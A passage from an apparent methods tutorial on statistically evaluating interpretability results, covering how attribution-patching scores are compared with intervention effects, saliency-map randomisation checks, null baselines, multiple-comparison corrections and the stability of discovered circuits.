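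Researchers often build a circuit by keeping the components with the highest attribution scores, and top-k overlap suits this use. However, the result depends on k, and a component at rank k + 1 adds no more to the overlap than one ranked last.

Absolute error is the only one of the five that tests whether the scores have the right size. It depends on the units of the output, so it helps to divide the error by the average absolute effect, which is 1.2 in the example. The relative errors are then 30%, 75% and 100%. A score of 0 for every component would have the same relative error, 100%, as the scores that were perfectly correlated with the effects but twice as large.

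Researchers sometimes report R², which for a straight-line fit is the square of Pearson's r. Syed and colleagues found an R² of 0.27 between attribution and activation patching for the connections of the small docstring model, so r was about 0.52. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and they infer that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. This doesn't follow if the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, because the slope is then r times the ratio of the two standard deviations. Two lists with equal spread and this correlation would also have a slope of about 0.52. Despite the weak correlation, the circuits they built from the highest scores matched the published ones better overall than ACDC's did.

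### Signs and pooling

Some components work against the right answer, so effects can be negative. Suppose three effects are 3, −2 and 0.5, and their attribution scores are −3, 2 and −0.5. The correlation between scores and effects is −1, but the correlation between their absolute values is 1. Absolute values suit claims about which components matter, and Syed and colleagues used them to choose connections. Claims about whether a component promotes or suppresses an answer require signed values.

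The result also depends on whether we take absolute values before or after averaging. If a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the others, its average effect is 0 but its average absolute effect is 2.

With many prompts, a researcher can compute a correlation within each prompt and average the results, or pool all the scores and effects into one correlation. Suppose one prompt has effects of 1, 2 and 3 and scores of 3, 2 and 1, while another has effects of 11, 12 and 13 and scores of 13, 12 and 11. The correlation is −1 within each prompt but 0.95 after pooling. The pooled correlation is high because the prompt with larger effects also has larger scores, even though the scores rank the components in reverse order within each prompt. Pooling is therefore misleading for a claim about which components mattered on a given prompt.

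Researchers can also average each component's scores and effects over all prompts before correlating them. This suits claims about a task as a whole, but it hides errors that cancel out between prompts.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, provide an example in which both signs and pooling matter. They studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions in five ways:

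- replacing words with synonyms
- using more general words
- reversing directions, such as "left" and "right"
- naming objects that weren't there
- deleting the instruction

One study computed attribution scores on 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations, then used activation patching to check the scores for some of the layers. The output measured was the model's error in predicting the demonstrated movement.

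In Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, scores and effects agreed closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972. In the other model, π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097. This was partly due to instructions with reversed directions, for which several layers had scores that were close to zero or slightly positive but effects that were strongly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251 but the Pearson correlation only to 0.097, so the scores for the other alterations were poor as well.

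Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that one shouldn't assume a good result for attribution patching on one model will carry over to another. The two models differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap. GR00T's correlations combine different layers and alterations, so they may be high partly because some alterations have larger effects in every layer. A separate correlation for each alteration would show whether the scores also identify the right layers.

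### Scores that leave out indirect effects

A low correlation can arise because the scores estimate something other than the measured effect. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied two reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers and which developers use to train it. A reward model's rating is a weighted sum of its final activations, and those are the sum of what each layer has added. Nadaf scored each component by its own share of this sum:

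sᵢ = w · (output of component i),

where w holds the weights. For the effects, Nadaf replaced each component's activations on a preferred answer with its activations on a rejected one.

Nadaf computed Spearman's correlation between the absolute attribution scores and absolute intervention effects of each model's 64 components. For the Skywork model, the correlations were −0.445 for helpfulness, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety, with a mean of −0.256. For ArmoRM, they were −0.282, 0.125 and 0.075, with a mean of −0.027. In ArmoRM's correctness example, Pearson's correlation was 0.42 while Spearman's was 0.125, and Nadaf attributes the difference to a few extreme components.

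Nadaf explains the mismatch by redundancy, since other components can compensate for the loss of a late layer. The scores also count only what a component adds directly to the final sum, leaving out its effects through later layers. In Skywork's helpfulness example, the last feed-forward layer had the highest score (5.60), but the first, which affects every later layer, had the largest effect (30.31). Attribution patching uses gradients that include these indirect effects, so Nadaf's result isn't evidence against it.

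The evidence is also limited, because each of these correlations comes from a single pair of answers, although the study covers about 695 pairs per model.

### Improving the estimates

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient that is less sensitive to local curvature. In GPT-2, for example, a neuron's activation function multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x. The gradient also reflects how that factor changes at x, while relevance patching, the paper's method, treats the factor as a constant. It also treats the scaling factor that the network applies between layers as a constant. The computation still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

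They tested eight models on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, in which the two names swapped roles. The table gives Pearson correlations with activation patching for four of the models, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
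|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The gains are large for feed-forward outputs in the GPT-2 models. They are often small for attention outputs, and the older method did slightly better on these in GPT-2 Small. Even relevance patching reached only 0.55 to 0.62 in Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study.

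Since these are Pearson correlations, a few components could account for much of the change. Attribution patching is known to be unreliable for GPT-2 Small's first feed-forward layer, which works almost like a second set of word embeddings. If that layer has some of the largest effects, a better estimate for it alone could raise the correlation a lot. Rank correlations would help show whether this happened.

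Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the other scores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that, on a single prompt, the errors in many components' scores have the same sign. The method therefore measures a small sample of components with high, medium and low scores, and adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured score. The rest of its 256 measurements per layer go to the components with the largest scores. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the mean absolute error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used to measure only the components with the largest scores.

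The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues estimated the correction from the highest-scoring components alone, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

This improvement would hardly affect correlation, because adding the same number to every unmeasured score doesn't change the Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlation among those components. Both approaches also found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction mainly helps researchers who need to know the size of effects.

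Zhang and colleagues also used each component's typical error on earlier prompts to correct its average effect over many prompts. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models on factual completion, but raised it by 52% in one of those models on the indirect-object task. The researchers suspect selection bias, because the corrections came mostly from prompts on which a component's score was high.

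### Altering groups of features

Altering one feature at a time can miss redundancy, as in the two-pathway network. If a classifier calls a review negative when it contains "awful" or "terrible", and a review contains both, only deleting both words changes the answer.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, test scores on groups. They draw random subsets S of a fixed size, replace the features in S with baseline values such as zeros or averages, and compute

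T = corr( Σ sᵢ , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) ),

where f is the network's output, the sum runs over the features in S, and the correlation is over subsets. This is often called faithfulness correlation.

If the effects of features simply add up, the correlation over all subsets of a given size equals Pearson's r for single features, for any size smaller than the full set. The scores that had a correlation of 0.99 in the earlier example would also get 0.99 for pairs and triples. Apart from sampling error, a different result for groups therefore shows that the features interact.

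Sensitivity-n, which Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, is a stricter condition:

Σ sᵢ = f(x) − f(x with S set to 0), for every subset S of n features.

When n is the total number of features, this condition is called completeness, and it means that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its output on the baseline. When features interact, no set of scores can satisfy the condition for every n. In the review example, if the output is 1 for negative and 0 otherwise, both words need a score of 0 for n = 1, but their scores must add up to 1 for n = 2. Since the equality rarely holds exactly, researchers compute the correlation for several values of n.

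The same problem arises when we patch components i and j together, because the joint effect includes, besides their individual effects, a term of roughly δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ describes how the two interact. Scores that predict every individual effect perfectly can therefore still mispredict the effect of patching a whole circuit.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) replaces the correlation with a squared error. Its measure, infidelity, is

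INFD = average over I of ( I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²,

where I is a random change to the input and φ holds the scores, expressed per unit of change. If a feature has a score of 2 and I lowers it by 0.5, the predicted fall in the output is 1.0. An actual fall of 0.7 contributes 0.09. Lower is better, so T would be −INFD. Unlike a correlation, infidelity penalises scores that are all too large by the same factor.

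The result depends on how the researcher chooses I. With a very small amount of random noise as I, the gradient gets a nearly perfect infidelity score, even at a saturated point where removing the feature would eliminate the whole output. Setting features to zero instead can give the same gradient a very bad score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the choice of altered inputs as separate from the choice between an average error and a correlation. This distinction is useful because two measures may disagree about an explanation only because the input was altered differently for each.

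Altering many features at once also produces inputs unlike anything the network saw in training. If half the words in a review are removed, the output may change because the text is garbled rather than because those particular words are gone. The number of features altered together can also change which ones seem important. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the main subject stood out as important only with the larger squares.

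Patched activations can have the same problem, so Nadaf's software measures how far each one lies from normal activations and flags the outliers, especially those with large effects.

Researchers can choose more natural baselines, such as the average of the training data or replacements from a generative model, both of which Bhatt and colleagues mention. As with circuits, the choice affects the result. Some attribution methods also use a baseline, and a method that measures contributions relative to zero has an advantage if the test replaces features with zeros. A comparison between methods should therefore include at least one baseline that none of them used.

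## What should an attribution correlation be compared with?

Statistical software usually prints a p-value next to a correlation. It calculates the p-value from

t = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)),

which assumes that the n pairs of scores and effects are independent draws, and tests whether the true correlation is zero. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a correlation of 0.2 gives p = 0.016. This is weak evidence for an attribution method, because the components of a network aren't independent draws and even a trivial score can have a correlation well above zero.

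### Pairs that aren't independent

The number of feature pairs can be much larger than the amount of independent data. *DifFRACT* (2026) studies FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model, and compares the predicted influence of one feature on another with the measured effect of ablating the first. Each graph has 30 features, so it has 870 ordered pairs (30 × 29). In the part of the model that processes the image, the Spearman correlation averaged 0.68, close to the 0.72 in earlier work by Ameisen and colleagues.

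Each feature is the source in 29 of those pairs, so one unusually strong feature can raise 29 predictions and 29 effects together. A correlation of 0.07 would be significant at the 0.05 level if there were 870 independent pairs, but it would have to be 0.36 if there were only 30. A correlation of 0.68 would be significant in both cases, while 0.2 would be significant only if all 870 pairs were treated as independent. A safer test keeps each feature's predictions together by shuffling the 30 features instead of the 870 pairs.

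Pooling prompts causes the same problem. A hundred prompts and 144 heads give 14,400 pairs, enough to make a correlation of 0.016 "significant", even though the heads are the same on every prompt.

Some pairs of attribution score and patching effect carry no information. In a model like GPT-2, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. If two prompts first differ at the tenth token, patching anything before it changes nothing, and both the score and the effect are exactly zero. If ten components have scores and effects whose sizes are unrelated, adding ten of these zero pairs raises the Spearman correlation between absolute scores and absolute effects from 0 to 0.86. *DifFRACT* avoids this by discarding pairs in which both numbers are below 10⁻¹².

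### Shuffling within a layer or position

Even after removing the zeros and counting the data correctly, we are still comparing the correlation with zero. Zero is the expected correlation for random scores, which *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) uses as a baseline representing a complete absence of faithfulness. A score based only on a head's layer can do much better. If differences between layers account for half the variance in the effects, giving every head its layer's average effect produces a correlation of 0.71, even though it doesn't distinguish between heads in the same layer.

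To remove this advantage, researchers can shuffle the scores within each layer and recompute the correlation. Each layer keeps its average score, so the null correlations are centred on

r₀ = Σ nₗ (s̄ₗ − s̄)(ēₗ − ē) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² Σ(eᵢ − ē)²),

where layer l has nₗ components with an average score of s̄ₗ and an average effect of ēₗ. This is the part of the correlation that comes from differences between layers.

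Suppose half the variance in both lists lies between layers, the layer averages agree perfectly, and the correlation within layers is 0.2. The overall correlation is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and with 12 layers of 12 heads, the reported p-value is below 10⁻¹⁴. Shuffling the scores within each layer gives a null distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.04, so z is 2.3 and p is about 0.01. The scores contain some information about individual heads, but far less than a reader would infer from a correlation of 0.6.

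The same test works for token positions. On the indirect-object task, most of the large effects may occur at the names and the last token, and shuffling within each position tests whether the scores do more than pick out those tokens. But the test needs several components in each group. A transformer has only one feed-forward block per layer, so if a researcher has one score for each block, shuffling within layers changes nothing and p = 1. Shuffling within layers also can't show whether an attribution method finds the right layers, which may be what the researcher cares about.

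### Activation size as a rival

A simple baseline for attribution patching uses only the size of the change in activation, without the gradient. It may predict the effects of patching fairly well because larger changes tend to have larger effects.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) consider a neuron with random, normally distributed weights and two equal-sized groups of inputs, where every activation in one group is at least 10 times as large as any in the other. They prove that the group with smaller activations has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. Large activations therefore tend to contribute more even when the layers above them are untrained.

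Researchers can compute the rival's correlation on the same components and compare it with the method's. The correlations above 0.95 that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reported for relevance patching would be much less impressive if activation size alone reached 0.9. A partial correlation measures what the scores add:

r_partial = (r_se − r_sx r_ex) / √((1 − r_sx²)(1 − r_ex²)),

where s is the score, e the effect and x the rival. If scores and effects have a correlation of 0.7, scores and sizes 0.8, and sizes and effects 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.46. All three should use absolute values, since a size has no sign. A method that also predicts the direction of each effect has an advantage that this comparison leaves out.

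### Recomputing both lists on a random network

To apply the test that Méloux and colleagues describe to an attribution correlation, one randomises the network's weights, computes new attribution scores, alters each component of the randomised network to measure its effect, and correlates the new scores with the new effects.

This null can produce very high correlations, for a reason that has little to do with mechanisms. The errors of attribution patching come from curvature, so if the output is linear in the altered activation, every score equals its effect and the correlation is 1 regardless of the weights. When the output is only roughly linear, and the errors are unrelated to the scores,

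r = 1 / √(1 + v),

where v is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the scores. The correlation is 0.995 for v = 0.01, 0.89 for v = 0.25 and 0.71 for v = 1. It therefore reflects how curved the network is over the distance that the intervention moves the activation.

A randomly initialised transformer may well be close to linear in this sense. With typical small starting weights, it attends almost evenly to all the tokens, and altering one head shifts the residual stream only slightly. Training can make the network respond more sharply, for instance when a head learns to attend to a single name. A trained network could then have a correlation of 0.75 while randomly initialised copies have 0.95, even if the trained network's scores correctly identified its most important heads.

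A more basic problem is that random networks are not a suitable null for the claim that attribution scores are accurate. The components of an untrained network also affect its output, and a good method should predict those effects. If a method were perfect, so that every score equalled its component's effect, its correlation would be 1 on the trained network and on every random network, and the p-value would be 1.

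Random copies of the network are better suited to testing claims about learned structure, but those claims need a different statistic. One candidate is the share of the total absolute effect that comes from the five most important heads. If the effects of 144 heads were normally distributed around zero, that share would be about 11%. A share of 60% in the trained network, compared with 10% to 15% in random copies, would be good evidence that training had concentrated the task in a few heads. This test doesn't use the attribution scores, except perhaps to find the heads.

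### Measurements on randomised networks

No one seems to have published measurements of the correlation between attribution scores and intervention effects in randomised networks, so the argument about linearity remains a prediction. The nearest evidence is in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021), which measured the infidelity of integrated gradients while randomising a network layer by layer from the output down. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies it by the difference between the two. Infidelity is the squared error between predicted and actual changes in output.

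In Inception, an image classifier, average infidelity over ten images was 2.8 before randomisation and 0.06 with only the last layer randomised. It then rose to 12.7 million at its highest and was 1.4 million with every layer randomised. In a BERT model that they had trained to classify sentiment, the averages stayed below 10⁻¹⁶ throughout. (The paper also gives 0.75 for one sentence with the unrandomised BERT, which is hard to reconcile with those averages.)

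Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the rise in infidelity on Inception to random weights making the network's function less smooth, and note that the rise depends on how they drew the weights. Infidelity fell when they replaced the activation functions with smoother ones. This supports the idea that how well attributions fit a random network depends on the network's curvature, and suggests that some random networks are far from linear. But infidelity also grows with the scale of the output. An infidelity of 12.7 million corresponds to typical errors of about 3,600 units, so the outputs had probably become huge. A larger scale alone wouldn't lower a correlation. The BERT averages are so small that they may be little more than rounding error.

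### The randomisation check for saliency maps

Attribution researchers have used random networks before, in a test that doesn't measure intervention effects. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that produce saliency maps, which are attribution scores for the pixels of an image. They measured how similar a method's map for an image on the trained network was to its map for the same image on a randomised version. A method fails if its map barely changes, because the map then can't depend much on what the network has learned.

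In the main version, they randomised the weights one layer after another, starting at the output. They also randomised layers individually. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

They used four measures of similarity:

- Spearman's correlation between the signed scores
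- Spearman's correlation between their absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images
- Pearson's correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the edges in each map

Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all of the network's weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

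For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. Randomising the top layers reduced the signed correlation to zero almost immediately, while the other three measures stayed high and the bird in one photograph remained visible in the attribution map. Part of the reason is that integrated gradients multiplies by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero in any network. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues left out this multiplication, SSIM fell by about half.

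Results for newer methods also depend on the measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that maps from LIME and KernelSHAP keep a HOG similarity of about 0.86 after full randomisation, although their rank correlation is low. Both methods score blocks of pixels derived from the image, so the outlines of the blocks stay the same when the network changes.

Passing this check is different from having accurate scores. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂). New weights give a new gradient, so the method passes. The gradient also predicts every intervention effect exactly, whatever the weights. Its correlation with the effects would therefore be 1 for both the original and the random network, and a test against the random-network null could never reject.

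### Why the check can't rank methods

Adebayo and colleagues presented the check as a way to reject unsuitable methods, but researchers have also used the similarity scores to rank methods. Binder and colleagues found that these rankings can be wrong. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than both in the randomisation check.

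One cause is noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Binder and colleagues prove that, if the average scores are fixed and the covariance isn't negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Maps of pure random noise have zero covariance, so they get the best possible score.

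Even partial noise improves a method's result in the randomisation check. Suppose a method fails completely, producing identical maps with variance 1 before and after the weights are randomised. Adding independent noise with variance 1 to each map leaves their covariance at 1 but doubles both variances. The correlation between the maps therefore falls from 1 to about 0.5, although the method is no more sensitive to the weights than before. Gradients in deep networks tend to be noisy, which gives gradient methods an advantage in this check.

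The other cause is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it unchanged. The lower layers still don't respond to some parts of the image, and large activations still tend to dominate. Networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer, can give nearly the same output after that layer is randomised. An accurate map should then change little, and a method whose map changes more is probably adding noise. Binder and colleagues therefore accept the check as a test of whether randomisation affects the map at all, but reject using it to compare methods that pass.

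The task also affects how similar the maps are. In an image with one object on a plain background, nearly any network will respond mainly to the object, so the maps will look alike. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld raised this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), they combined several objects in one image, so that the relevant and irrelevant parts were in different places, and Guided Backpropagation passed the sanity check. Results differ again for text, where Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that integrated gradients changed substantially when they randomised BERT.

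### Revised versions of the check

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs. One, the smooth version, averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes some of the noise in the maps. With this change, similarity after randomisation rose most for gradient methods, and the largest gap between methods in SSIM shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore accounts for only part of the gap, unless much of it remained after averaging over 50 copies.

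The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It calculates

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original map, ê is the map from a fully randomised network, and ξ is the entropy of the map's scores after sorting them into bins. The idea is that a random network's output is more uncertain, so an accurate map should become more disordered. This ranked the methods very differently from the original check and put Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods.

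Random attributions should come last in any such ranking, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked slightly below them. Random maps score about zero because their entropy is about the same before and after randomisation, so any method can fall below them if randomisation makes its maps more orderly. Entropy also doesn't measure where the scores are, so a map could get a good result while highlighting the wrong pixels.

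Hedström and colleagues tested the reliability of all three versions by checking whether small disturbances left the results unchanged and large ones changed them. Scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. One of the revised versions came first in all 16 comparisons, but many of the differences were within the noise. Every attribution method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some extent under randomisation and so passed the yes-or-no test.

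### Choosing a comparison

Comparisons that use intervention effects can also mislead, because the effects may reflect the network's reaction to unfamiliar inputs. *AttributionLab* (2023) simulated this in networks with known correct attributions and concluded that altering pixels was an unreliable way to judge attribution methods under these conditions. Beating any of the first three comparisons in the table shows only that the scores predict the effects of the alteration used.

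| Comparison | What a good result supports | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Zero correlation, with the printed p-value | Scores and effects are related, if the pairs are independent | That the scores beat a trivial rule |
| Scores shuffled within a layer or position | The scores distinguish components within those groups | That the method finds the right layers or positions |
| Activation size or position alone | The method adds information to the simple rule | That the network learned what the scores describe |
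| Scores and effects recomputed on random networks | Training made the effects easier for this method to predict | That the scores are accurate or found a mechanism |
| Randomisation check for saliency maps | The map depends on the network's weights | That the scores predict effects, or which passing method is better |

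## How should results be reported when many layers, components or statistics are tried?

Probing every layer and reporting the best one makes a high score more likely to occur by chance. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained linear probes to detect whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. They probed every second layer of four open language models, or 13 to 17 layers per model. They trained the probes on questions in textbook prose and tested them on questions in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial.

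As a check, they retrained the probes on shuffled training labels. The AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to guessing. But their main results use the best layer for each model and style. When they also picked the best layer for the shuffled probes, the AUROC averaged 0.54 to 0.58, depending on the style, and the highest score was 0.622. With real labels, they report 0.71 to 0.77.

Chance alone could produce much of this rise. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 14 independent layers would average about 0.57.

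The fair comparison for a best-layer score is therefore another best-layer score, not 0.488. The range of 0.71 to 0.77 is well above the best shuffled scores, but it seems to come from an analysis whose test questions included rewritten training questions. On unseen questions in the clinical-note style, the four models scored between 0.607 and 0.681, only 0.03 to 0.07 above their best shuffled scores. Mishra and colleagues give just one shuffled score per model and style, so it's hard to tell whether gaps this small are due to chance.

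### Bonferroni correction

If 12 layers contain no information about a property and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one layer passes at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each layer needs p ≤ 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

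With 100 null draws, however, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, so no layer can pass. The researcher needs at least 239 draws, which allow a p-value of 1/240, and even then a layer passes only if it beats all of them. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads this way would take at least 2,879 draws.

### Using the maximum as the statistic

The alternative is to make the best score the test statistic:

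T = max(T₁, T₂, …, T₁₂).

For every null draw, the researcher scores all 12 layers and keeps the highest score. This leaves one test, so 19 draws are enough for a p-value of 0.05. The maximum also accounts for similarity between layers. If all 12 layers give nearly the same score, the null maximum is barely higher than a single layer's score, whereas Bonferroni still divides the significance threshold by 12.

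A significant result means that at least one layer stands out. The researcher can find out which by comparing each layer's score with the same null maxima. This controls false positives among individual layers only if the null scores of uninformative layers behave the same way whether or not other layers contain the property.

The layers' scores must also be on a common scale. Suppose null accuracies average 0.60 at layer A, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.50 at layer B, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The trained network scores 0.62 at A and 0.58 at B. Layer B is eight standard deviations above its null mean. But the observed maximum is A's 0.62, which about a third of the null maxima would match or exceed. In the place-name experiment, where the null networks kept the trained embeddings, every null maximum would be at least the embeddings' R² of 0.45, so a later layer could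 pass only by exceeding 0.45, however far it was above the random layers.

The researcher can put layers on a common scale by subtracting each layer's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation before taking the maximum. The mean and standard deviation should be calculated from all B + 1 scores, which are the B null scores and the observed one. If the observed score is left out, each null score affects its own standardization but the observed score doesn't, which makes the observed score look more unusual. Ranking the scores within each layer would also provide a common scale, but it needs many more draws because, with 12 layers, up to 12 draws can each rank first in some layer and tie for the maximum.

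The same approach works for someone who tries several statistics, such as accuracy, AUROC and log loss. They compute all three for every null draw, put them on a common scale and keep the highest.

### Allowing some false discoveries

A researcher screening hundreds of components may accept a few false positives to find more real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the components that pass. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and passes the first k components.

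The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs fewer null draws than Bonferroni if several components have real effects. With 12 layers and 100 draws, a layer that beats every draw has p = 0.0099. At the 0.05 level, one or two such layers would fail, because the thresholds for the smallest and second-smallest p-values are 0.0042 and 0.0083. Three would pass, because the third threshold is 0.0125. With 144 heads, at least 29 would have to beat all 100 draws. The procedure's usual guarantee on the false discovery rate assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way.

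Controlling the false discovery rate is reasonable for choosing heads to study further. If a paper's conclusion depends on one particular head, the maximum is safer.

### Raw differences and z-scores

Either the raw difference or z can be reported with a p-value as an effect size. The raw difference is easier to interpret, because z also increases when the null standard deviation shrinks. If a probe is 4 points more accurate than the null average, z is 2 when the null standard deviation is 2 points and 40 when it is 0.1 points.

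The null scores may vary little because the test set is large. If sampling error causes most of their spread, a test set four times as large halves the standard deviation and doubles z, even though the probe is no better. Using the normal distribution to convert a large z into a tiny p-value is also risky, because 20 null draws are far too few to show how often extreme scores occur.

Nor can z-scores rank different kinds of explanation. Here is an invented example:

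| Statistic | Observed | Null mean | Null standard deviation | Raw difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Circuit fidelity | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Attribution correlation | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.084 | 0.50 | 6 |

The circuit has the lowest z, although it reproduces most of the network's behaviour and the null circuits reproduce very little. The probe's z can't exceed 10, because accuracy can't exceed 1. The correlation's z depends on the number of components. Shuffling the scores of 144 heads would give the standard deviation of 0.084, but with 1,000 components the same correlation of 0.5 would have a z of about 16. Raw differences can't rank the three either, because accuracy and correlation measure different things.

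A useful report includes the observed score, the mean and range of the null scores, the number of draws, the p-value and the raw difference. If it also includes z, readers can tell whether a large z comes from a large raw difference or a narrow spread of null scores.

### Variation that null draws don't measure

A bootstrap can estimate how much the observed score would change with different prompts, which the spread of the null scores doesn't measure. It repeatedly draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and recomputes the score. Using 1,000 resamples, Mishra and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.802 for their probe on Llama-3-8B for textbook questions, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.86. When resampling, they kept the correct and incorrect answers to each question together, because treating them as independent would have made the interval too narrow.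 They also warn that extracting the activations on a different type of GPU can change individual scores by about 0.02.

For an interval around the raw difference between the observed and null scores, both scores should come from the same resampled prompts. Kong and Li paired scores this way to compare probes on full and shortened prompts, using the same prompt pairs for both probes in each of 2,000 bootstrap samples.

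The explanation itself can also change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separate variation caused by the choice of data from sensitivity to the method's settings. They studied three tasks, including indirect objects, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To measure the effect of the data, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets and reran circuit discovery on each. To measure the effect of settings, they kept the data fixed and varied choices such as whether to combine scores by their mean or median. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index:

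J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit).

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have a Jaccard index (J) of 60/140, or 0.43. Another measurement was how often each circuit's answer differed from the full network's.

They found that circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change, partly because an edge's exact effect varied widely from prompt to prompt. Faster approximations added more error. This instability is a good reason to doubt a claim that particular edges form the circuit for a task, but it is less of a problem for a claim about fidelity, because different circuits can have the same fidelity.

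Wu and colleagues traced some of the instability to the discovery method. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four sets of 1,000, found a circuit from each, and compared all six pairs. Their own method, which more closely follows how each activation changes between two inputs, produced circuits that overlapped about as much as, or more than, those from a standard method. Four circuits are few for estimating variation, and the six comparisons aren't independent because each circuit appears in three of them.

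Prompt wording mattered even more. On the task of choosing between singular and plural verbs, the prompt templates for GPT-2 small fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. A bootstrap over prompts from a single template could therefore give a narrow interval that entirely misses the variation between templates.

Overlap between circuits also needs a baseline, because larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each contain a proportion k of the edges have an expected Jaccard index J of about k/(2 − k), which is 0.03 for 5% of the edges and 0.33 for 50%. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more in models with fewer nonzero weights. Circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the increase wasn't good evidence that the models had come to use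 one circuit per task.

Rerunning a method with new random seeds shows whether its output is stable for one trained network. A claim about an architecture requires several networks trained from different seeds. Settings, unlike seeds, aren't a random sample from anything, so a standard deviation across them has no clear meaning, and it is better to report the result for each setting.

### Choosing the statistic in advance

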